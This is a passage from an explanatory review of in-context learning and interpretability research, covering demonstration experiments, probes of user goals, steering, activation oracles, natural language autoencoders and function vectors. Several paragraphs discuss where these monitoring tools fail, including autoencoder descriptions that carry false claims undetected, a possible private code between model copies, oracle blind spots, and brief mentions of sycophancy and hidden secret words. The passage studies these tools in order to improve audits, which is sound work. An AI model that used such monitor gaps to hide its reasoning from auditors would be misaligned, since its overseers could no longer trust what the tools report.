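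With random labels, accuracy was better than guessing but hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With invented labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with invented labels as with ordinary ones. The same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not adopt flipped labels, so a model that fails to flip familiar labels may still be able to learn a mapping.

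However, a model can use invented labels correctly without learning a new rule. If it can already tell good reviews from bad ones, it only needs to work out that "0" means bad in this prompt. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition. Wei, Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test, using lists of numbers that a linear rule divided into "foo" and "bar". Large enough models could do this too, although the task offers no obvious existing category to rename.

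The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both at successive stages and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### When demonstrations contradict each other

A wrong label matters most when the demonstrations are the model's only source for the rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, built two tasks of this kind. In one, the model must work out whether a question mark means plus, minus or times. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. Three of the four demonstrations fit addition, which gives 9, but the third fits subtraction, which gives 3. The other task uses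 made-up words for colours and objects.

Without demonstrations, the four models tested (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) scored 32 to 42 percent on the arithmetic task, close to guessing among three operations, and 3 to 8 percent on the made-up words. With four correct demonstrations, they scored between 82 and 99 percent. One wrong demonstration then lowered scores by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and the drop persisted with seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one. The errors were also systematic. When the wrong demonstration changed a correct arithmetic answer to an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong operation 81 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

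If each demonstration tripled the odds of the rule it fits, seven demonstrations of addition and one of subtraction would leave odds of $3^7/3=729$ to 1 for addition, and the wrong demonstration would hardly matter. The models evidently do not weigh demonstrations equally. Jiao and colleagues also found that the damage depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the prompt, although the demonstrations were interchangeable.

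### How accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations

The early studies found that a few demonstrations were enough. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) tested up to 2,000 demonstrations, and a model with 350 million parameters did best with just one on six of ten datasets. Small recent models can behave similarly. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) asked five instruct models whether one sentence follows from another, and found that a few representative demonstrations worked at least as well as larger sets.

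Other tasks keep benefiting from more demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that accuracy levelled off at around 16 to 32 demonstrations with two labels but was still rising at 128 with more labels. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Bertsch and colleagues also found continued gains, particularly for tasks with many labels, and less sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations. One reason is that two demonstrations can show both labels of a two-label task, whereas a task with 50 labels needs at least 50 demonstrations to show each label once.

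Demonstrations can help even when they reveal nothing about the answer. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models read a random walk through a graph and had to name the node two steps to the right of a given one. The demonstrations used graphs of the same shape with the nodes assigned differently, so the models could not simply copy the answer. In every model tested, accuracy rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32, though the gains shrank. Accuracy rose even when the demonstrations used a graph of a different shape, so they must have conveyed something about what to do with a graph.

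The largest current models do not always benefit from demonstrations. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on controlling a robot. Without a demonstration, the model succeeded in 22.9 percent of episodes. Adding one demonstration, as images or as text, did not raise the rate. On tasks where the model had never succeeded before, it succeeded in 2 of 150 episodes with image demonstrations and in none with text demonstrations.

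### One curve for demonstrations and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, gives a formula for how behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations. It also covers steering of the residual stream. Let $p$ be the probability that the model behaves as the demonstrations do, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $m$ the strength of the steering. Then

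$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

The left side is the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour. Its starting value is $b$, which is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids. The number $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the demonstrations supply, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further demonstrations lose value. In the last term, steering adds a fixed amount $a$ to the log-odds for each unit of strength. The example in the previous section, in which each demonstration tripled the odds, starting from 1 to 99, corresponds to $b=-4.60$, $\gamma=1.10$ and $\alpha=0$.

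For another example, take $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that evidence grows with the square root of $N$. Four demonstrations give log-odds of $-6+1.5\times2=-3$, a probability of 0.05. Sixteen give 0, or 0.5, and 36 give 3, or 0.95. The crossover, where the log-odds reach zero, is at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Without steering this is $(6/1.5)^2=16$. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers it to $(3/1.5)^2=4$, so in this example it replaces twelve demonstrations.

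Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 demonstrations of how a particular character would answer yes-or-no questions. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five sets of questions. The correlation was 0.96 for flipped labels on financial news, which took substantially more demonstrations. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, and that model switched after only a few demonstrations of a character. The formula failed when steering was very strong, and behaviour drifted towards guessing.

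A sharp switch on such a curve would imply that the log-odds had crossed zero and that researchers could move the crossover by a predictable amount, but not that anything inside the model had switched on. As in the previous section's example, the evidence grows smoothly and only the probability changes abruptly. Accuracy can make the change look even sharper, because if a model always gives its most likely answer, raising the right answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

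### Different mechanisms can give the same curve

The good fit is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than it may seem. With two possible answers, softmax makes the probability of each an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Any mechanism that steadily raises this difference will therefore produce an S-shaped curve, whether it recognises a stored task, fits a rule or copies labels from similar demonstrations. The more informative findings are that the effects of demonstrations and steering add together and that evidence grows as a power of $N$. But Bigelow and colleagues took the power from earlier measurements of language models. Bayes' rule does not supply it, and would give $\alpha=0$ if each demonstration carried the same independent evidence.

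They also fitted averages over 100 randomly chosen sets of demonstrations for each condition, and an average can hide abrupt changes in individual prompts. If a model switched after 5 demonstrations in some prompts, 15 in others and 40 in the rest, the average would still climb gradually.

Demonstrations may also raise accuracy by teaching a model how to write the answer. In Liu's experiment with four animals, the models gave the right word a probability of almost zero without demonstrations, so they would have failed a test that required that exact word. Yet when Liu compared only the four labels, the right one ranked first 80 to 95 percent of the time. Eight correct demonstrations raised the right word's probability to between 0.33 and 0.82, but they did not improve the ranking in two of the three models. The right label came first 78 percent of the time in both, down from 80 percent in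 Pythia-1B and 95 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The demonstrations taught those two models the form of the answer but did not make them better at telling the animals apart.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by designing the prompts carefully. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) balances the labels in its prompts where possible, so that a model cannot gain just by matching how often each answer appears. The model could still benefit from seeing the format. Random labels keep the format and the set of answers the same, so the difference in performance between correct and random labels shows how much the pairing of inputs with answers contributes. Even a large difference would not show whether the model had learned a new rule or new names for categories it already had.

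## Reading the user's goal from a model's internal state

Answers show what a model does with a prompt, but not what information it had about the user's goal before it wrote its first word. Researchers can look for that information with a probe, the simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To train one, they need messages whose senders' goals they already know. They run the model on each message, save the residual stream at one layer and position, and fit the classifier to the saved vectors. The model's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear and turn a vector $h$ into a probability:

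$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for messages with one goal and close to 0 for messages with the other. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 2, for example, $p$ is 0.88.

### Controls that a probe needs

A probe can score well without detecting the user's goal. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and when these outnumber the training messages, a linear classifier can almost always separate the messages by label, however they are labeled. Researchers therefore test the probe on messages they left out of training. They also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to measure how high a probe can score when the labels are unrelated to the messages.

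Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. If every sender who wants criticism writes "blunt", the probe may only be detecting that word. A bag-of-words baseline, which uses only the words a message contains, measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the goal. Researchers can also leave all messages with a particular phrasing out of the training data, then test the probe on them.

Kwon used all of these controls. The study used 120 messages, pairing each of 60 objects with two wishes, to have the object recognised or to have it evaluated. Both messages about an object ended with identical words, and only the clause before them revealed the wish. In that clause, the sender either expressed pride in something they rarely share or asked for blunt criticism before publishing. Each wish had eight phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth.

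In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels, its accuracy never exceeded 0.61, and the bag-of-words baseline scored 0.48, no better than guessing. Kwon also ran a deliberately flawed version in which the wording gave the answer away, and the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main experiment therefore suggests that the model computes the signal over several layers. Since the final words were identical, attention heads must have carried the information from the earlier clause.

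The probe reached 1.00 in all six models tested. It reached 0.99 in the base versions of two of them, so those models learn to represent the wish by predicting text, before any training to follow users.

Another weakness of the messages was that only the senders who wanted evaluation gave an instruction, so a probe could have detected the instruction instead of the wish. Kwon rewrote the other messages so that those senders also gave an instruction, to celebrate with them and leave out the notes. Probe accuracy stayed between 0.89 and 1.00 in the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for a bag-of-words baseline.

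### Wishes that the sender does not state

The probe might have been detecting warmth rather than the unstated wish in messages that only mentioned a birthday present or a portfolio, since a present is the warmer subject. To separate the two, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.50 for guessing. Llama's signal evidently depends a good deal on the setting.

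In another test, senders described a difficulty and wanted either support or practical help, again without saying which. Accuracy was 0.71 to 0.86 across the six models, compared with 0.57 for bag-of-words. These scores are well below the perfect scores for stated wishes, but they are better evidence that models infer goals, because the goals were unstated.

### When the reply ignores the wish

Kwon then measured how often replies respected a wish for recognition, meaning that they acknowledged the object without offering feedback. Kwon scored the replies using a list of feedback phrases. On 60 replies, these scores matched the majority of three human raters 88 percent of the time. The table also shows how often replies respected the wish under steering.

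| Model | Wish respected by default | Wish respected under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Size does not fully explain why only three of the models often ignored the wish, since Mistral-7B did better than the larger Qwen-14B. A plain instruction worked nearly as well as steering. Telling Qwen-3B outright what the sender wanted raised its rate of respecting that wish to 0.93. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 0.45, apparently because it prompted the model to offer help.

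### Why the first steering direction failed

Kwon first tried steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. This direction is the average activation for one user wish minus the average for the other. Directions of this kind can steer models to follow explicit instructions about length or format, but this one failed, and strengthening it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon attributes this to the averages mixing the user's wish with the model's tendency to offer feedback.

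For example, suppose activations had just two coordinates, one tied to offering feedback and the other to the sender's wish. The averages for the two groups of messages differ by 2 on the feedback coordinate, which has a variance of 4, and by 1 on the wish coordinate, which has a variance of 0.25. The difference of means is then $(2,1)$, which lies mostly along the feedback coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, dividing each difference by that coordinate's variance gives the direction that best separates the groups. That direction is $(2/4,\,1/0.25)=(0.5,\,4)$, which lies almost entirely along the wish coordinate. A logistic probe is trained to find a direction of this second kind.

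Kwon switched to the probe's direction and searched for a layer where it worked, settling on layer 30. With $v$ as that direction at unit length, $m$ as the average length of the activations at that layer and $c$ as the strength, steering changes the residual stream to

$$h'=h+c\,m\,v$$

The share of replies that respected the wish was 0.82 at $c=0.5$ and 0.98 at $c=1$, the value shown in the table. At $c=1.5$, the replies became incoherent.

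Because Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, the study does not establish which change mattered. A sweep over layers suggests that the layer did. Steering at layer 24 gave a rate of 0.67, hardly above the default, while steering at layer 28 gave 1.00, and Kwon says that steering at any given layer used the probe's direction. The probe can therefore detect the wish several layers before steering affects the reply. Kwon notes that this delay need not be the cause of the failure, because it may be just as common for features that models do act on.

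The evidence that the direction is special is weaker than the jump to 0.98 suggests. For 24 messages, Kwon steered each model towards evaluation and towards recognition, and counted how many more replies contained feedback in the first case. The difference was 14 in Qwen-3B and 16 in Qwen-7B. The largest differences among 48 random directions of the same length were only one reply smaller, at 13 and 15. For the messages about support and help, random directions did as well as the learned one.

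Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that senders had explicitly requested. In the two Qwen models, the share of these requests that received feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the direction is still not a simple switch for feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted to the replies alone. This argument is weak because nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect on behaviour, and because a model that withholds requested criticism is no longer attending to the user's goal.

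Kwon's study used mostly template messages, and its models were open ones with at most 14 billion parameters, except for one check on a 32-billion-parameter model. It showed the full chain from signal to steered reply for only two pairs of wishes: recognition or evaluation, and, on two models, venting or solving a problem. The study does not identify the weights involved.

### Who the user is, and whether the model will comply

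Other probes read characteristics of the user that can shape the answer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed LLaMa2Chat-13B for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained the probes on conversations written by language models playing users with assigned attributes. They appended the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activation at its last token. Accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across attributes.

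For steering, they trained separate probes on the last token of the user's message. These were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96, but steering with them changed the model's answers as intended 93 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 93 percent for the more accurate probes. As in Kwon's study, the best place to read a property differed from the best place to change it. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers used steering to set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

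The accuracy figures come from conversations with invented users. Chen and colleagues split these conversations into training and test sets without holding out phrasings, so a probe could score higher by using stereotyped wording that appears in both. The steering results are harder to explain this way, although a language model, GPT-4, judged whether each pair of answers matched the intended attributes.

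Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction in a model's internal state that predicts, before the reply begins, whether the model will follow an instruction. Steering along this direction improved compliance slightly. The direction was related more to how the prompt was phrased than to how difficult the instruction was. It worked on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction but not on new kinds of instruction, so it is not a general signal of whether the model will do as the user asked.

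### Activation oracles

A probe can detect only what its designer trained it to detect. To build Kwon's probe, for example, someone first had to think of asking whether a sender wanted recognition. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by training a copy of the model they wanted to study.

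The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a saved activation $v$ to the state $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle's training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions that the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

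An oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which is no better than giving the text to any capable model. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on facts stored in a model's weights but absent from its prompt. Some tests used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads internal state. In another test, models had learned the tastes of 100 invented people, and the prompt gave only a name. For the open models, the oracles got about 14 percent of these facts right, compared with 5 percent without oracle training.

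Most of those answers were therefore wrong, and the oracles had no training in expressing doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and reduced both false details and vague answers, though false details remain common. A useful check is to ask the same question several times. Single answers about the secret words were right 46.6 percent of the time. In cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases reached that level of agreement.

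The choice of score matters too. On a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it nearly always answered "No". Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random sycophantic case a higher probability of "Yes" than a random case without sycophancy, was 0.83. Guessing would give 0.50, so the activations did contain a signal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, which can be present in an activation without appearing in the answer. So an oracle that finds no wish for recognition has not shown that the wish is missing. For a narrow question with labelled examples, a linear probe is still a better choice, because Bauer and colleagues found that extra training on specific tasks did not make oracles outperform simple probes.

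### Natural language autoencoders

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the studied model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone.

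Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training starts from a substitute. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised text snippets by guessing what a model reading them would be attending to, and both copies learned from these summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of them. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

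$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score would also be high if the two copies had developed a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also checked the descriptions against facts they could verify independently, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

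One of their cases involved a wrong inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from faulty training data. Two findings supported this explanation. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply, and the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

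### How a description can be plausible and wrong

The same descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were more reliable than statements about details, and that statements recurring at several nearby tokens were more often true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

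Training rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if parts of the description are false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. Suppose a description of the birdhouse message mentions a handmade object, a proud sender and a wish for criticism. The first two details might be enough to reconstruct the activation well, even if the wish for criticism, which is the detail that matters for the reply, is wrong.

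Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this weakness in one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked that description above a fluent copy with one added false claim in only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test also assumed that the autoencoder's original description was true, and it covered only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about what the model intends would be harder to judge.

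Newer training methods reduce false statements in descriptions of a model's activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train on the whole range of activations that could fit a description instead of a single one, which limits the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final training stage in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful for tasks such as working out when a book was written.

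Bazzani and Mossing nonetheless found that the studied model, Qwen3-8B, identified a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than when asked directly about the text. This held for almost every phrasing of the question. It suggests that the activations contain information about writers that the model does not readily put into words, but the verbalizer that produces the descriptions is itself a language model and could add inferences of its own.

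Developers use these tools to audit models before release, often to find out why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tools help with this. In one case, a model misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many edits like this renaming and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which ones would change the behaviour. Claude predicted no better with an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than it did from reading the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one led to the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

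Better training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused the model's error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Researchers have to change the prompt or the activation and run the model again to find that out.

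## Moving a task from one prompt to another inside the model

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. If the second run then behaves more like the first, the copied activation carried something that matters for the behaviour.

### Activation patching on one antonym prompt

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain the method with two short prompts. The clean prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", and the right continuation is "Dirty". The corrupted prompt is "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". It has the same layout, answers and query, but its demonstrations no longer show that the task is to give opposites. The procedure has four steps:

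1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save each attention head's output at the final arrow, where the model predicts the next word.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "Dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at the final arrow with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Subtract the first probability of "Dirty" from the new one, and repeat for every other head.

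If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's effect is 0.15. A single clean prompt would also bring over details of its own, so researchers often patch in the head's average output over many clean prompts. With $\bar a$ for that average, $\tilde p$ for the corrupted prompt and $y$ for the right answer, the effect of head $a$ is

$$\text{effect}(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

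The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the test can find. A head that carries only the layout or the word "Clean" scores zero on this test, because the corrupted prompt already supplies both.

### Task vectors and function vectors

In 2023, two groups showed that a single vector could carry a task from one prompt to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model the demonstrations "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They saved the entire residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. This saved state is the task vector. They then ran the real query, "Corn →", with no demonstrations, and overwrote the state at its arrow with the saved one. They used a dummy query so that the vector could not already contain the answer, "Yellow".

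Across 18 tasks and seven models, patching in the task's vector kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that demonstrations gave, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the query alone. Hendel and colleagues also left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for a different task. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77 and 78 percent of the time.

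Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from a few attention heads. They measured the patching effect of every head, using demonstrations with shuffled answers as the corrupted prompts, and averaged the effects over many tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate it:

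$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a_t$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads, which is the same for every task. Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. Unlike a task vector, $v_t$ does not replace the existing state.

Averaged over six tasks, the function vector raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it writes "tous les jours".

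### What a successful injection proves

The antonym vector is the same for every query, yet the model gives the right opposite for words that the researchers did not use to build the vector. The word pairs must therefore come from the model's weights. Injecting the vector is enough to trigger the task in a model that can already do it.

Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the weights produce the signal or how later layers use it. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers must process the signal further. This result roughly locates the computation but does not identify any weights.

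The vector does more than make a group of likely answers more probable, at least for antonyms. Researchers can check which words a vector favors with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores directly to an internal vector. The vector for naming capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Todd and colleagues also built a substitute antonym vector that matched the original's top 100 words. Its accuracy was 4.8 percent, against 48.2 percent for the original.

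*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports an even wider gap. In an instruct version of Gemma-2, the function vector for naming a word's first letter had a steering score of 1.00 and a logit-lens score of 0.08. For reversing a sentiment, the steering score was 0.36 and the logit-lens score was 1.00. How well a vector steers the model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how readable it is through the logit lens.

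Researchers can sometimes make new function vectors by adding and subtracting existing ones. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result should make the model give the last country's capital. With this vector, GPT-J gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it was given ten demonstrations instead. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right 6 percent of the time with the vector and 45 percent with demonstrations.

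### Which heads carry the task

Induction heads, which copy repeated patterns in a text, had been the leading explanation of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 percent of heads of each kind did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others.

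But the scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads still hurt it seriously. Induction heads mattered more for the broader measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, how much a longer context improves prediction, so the earlier and newer findings are partly about different abilities.

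The comparison favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers and chose induction heads for where they attend. They used separate tasks for choosing and testing, so the result is not circular. But few-shot accuracy began to rise at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, when induction heads appeared, and function vector heads emerged only at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

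### How demonstrations combine into one vector

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, while acknowledging that the mechanism is still poorly understood. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this idea on function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They let the final token read from only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the function vector $v_i$ that resulted. They then checked whether these partial vectors add up to the full one:

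$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ depends on the demonstration's position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. The weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the true vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting the sum recovered most of the true vector's effect.

Some demonstrations count more than others. In a prompt about the past tense, for example, "put → put" also fits copying, but "go → went" does not. Wang and colleagues built ten-demonstration prompts in which only three demonstrations showed which task was meant. When the demonstrations could not attend to one another, those three received 32 percent of the attention that function vector heads paid to demonstrations, close to the 30 percent of an equal split. In the intact model, they received 61 percent.

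This could improve the function vector by changing where heads read, through the queries and keys, or what they copy, through the values. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues mixed queries and keys from one run with values from another. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 when demonstrations cannot read one another, 0.50 when only the queries and keys come from the intact model, 0.35 when only the values do, and 0.60 when everything does. The contribution of queries and keys is their average gain over the two settings of the values:

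$$\tfrac12(0.50-0.30)+\tfrac12(0.60-0.35)=0.225$$

The values contribute 0.075 by the same method, and the queries and keys contribute the other 0.225 of the 0.30 gain. In the real experiments, queries and keys usually contributed more than values, and more consistently. The function vector therefore improves mainly because heads attend to the more informative demonstrations.

This differs from the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, which gives more weight to demonstrations whose inputs are similar to the query. But the study used simple word-mapping tasks, and it does not identify the earlier weights that make an informative demonstration stand out.

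### When the format of the prompt changes

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked, if less reliably, across 20 other prompt templates. Opiełka and colleagues varied the prompts more, presenting seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, as English word pairs, word pairs in another language and English multiple-choice questions. Two function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations.

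The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. Few of the concept vector heads were also function vector heads. In each of the four models, the two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

The researchers compared function vectors and concept vectors on a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without either vector, Llama-3.1-70B leaned towards the French translation. An antonym function vector from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French word pairs raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised that of an opening bracket. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" in all three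 cases, by 35 to 54 points.

However, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors, and almost none on prompts without demonstrations. The answers therefore do not depend mainly on the more abstract representation. A function vector represents the form of the answer as well as what the user wants.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Most of the tasks described so far have one-word answers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tried longer answers. Injected vectors worked well for finding the negating word in a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often", with peak accuracies of 80 to 90 percent. Accuracy was between 0 and 50 percent for finding the words that the negation applies to, although the test included only sentences that the models handled correctly with ten demonstrations.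 Task vectors did better than function vectors here, possibly because task vectors overwrite what earlier layers have computed.

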